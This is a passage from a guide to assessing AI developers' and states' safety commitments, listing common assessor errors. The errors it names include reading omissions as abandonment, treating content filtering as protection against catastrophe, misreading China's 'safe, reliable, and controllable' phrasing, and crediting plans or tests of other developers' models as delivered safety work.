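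### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to assume that whatever a document leaves out has been ignored or abandoned. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse, and the main framework has red lines for it. Similarly, AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of Chinese commitments. This does not establish that the company changed its mind, because the CnAISDA issued the new text in the name of its members and published no list of company signers with it.

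Another error is to count content control as protection against catastrophe. Asia Society reported in 2026 that Chinese regulators still focused more on whether AI output complied with state content rules than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A developer whose chatbot refuses banned political subjects has shown some skill at building filters, but has not shown that it has built one that blocks help with biological weapons. The same is true of an American developer whose chatbot filters out insults.

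Official vocabulary makes this error more likely. Chinese policy calls for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". This can sound like a call to prevent systems from escaping their operators' control, but the Jamestown Foundation expects the Communist Party's priorities for internal security and its military to shape what the phrase means. An assessor should find out who is supposed to control what. The answer may also be changing. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported two developments that an account from early 2026 would miss: China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, and the standards committee TC260 had published a third version of its safety framework.

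Assessors also grade plans as if they had already been carried out. CAICT's intention to verify the Chinese commitments should not count as verification, and a law that requires four votes has not yet stopped a training run. Published scores can add to the confusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written policies, which helps to find gaps in them, but a company with a perfect score there would earn only a 1 here for each promise. The mistake is especially easy to make with a new state programme, because assessors may have only a plan to read.

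A related mistake is to credit a programme for work on other developers' models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports show that it has people who can run difficult tests, which BIGAI and the Korean project have yet to show. The reports do not show whether those people have tested any of the laboratory's own models, or what happened if a model failed.
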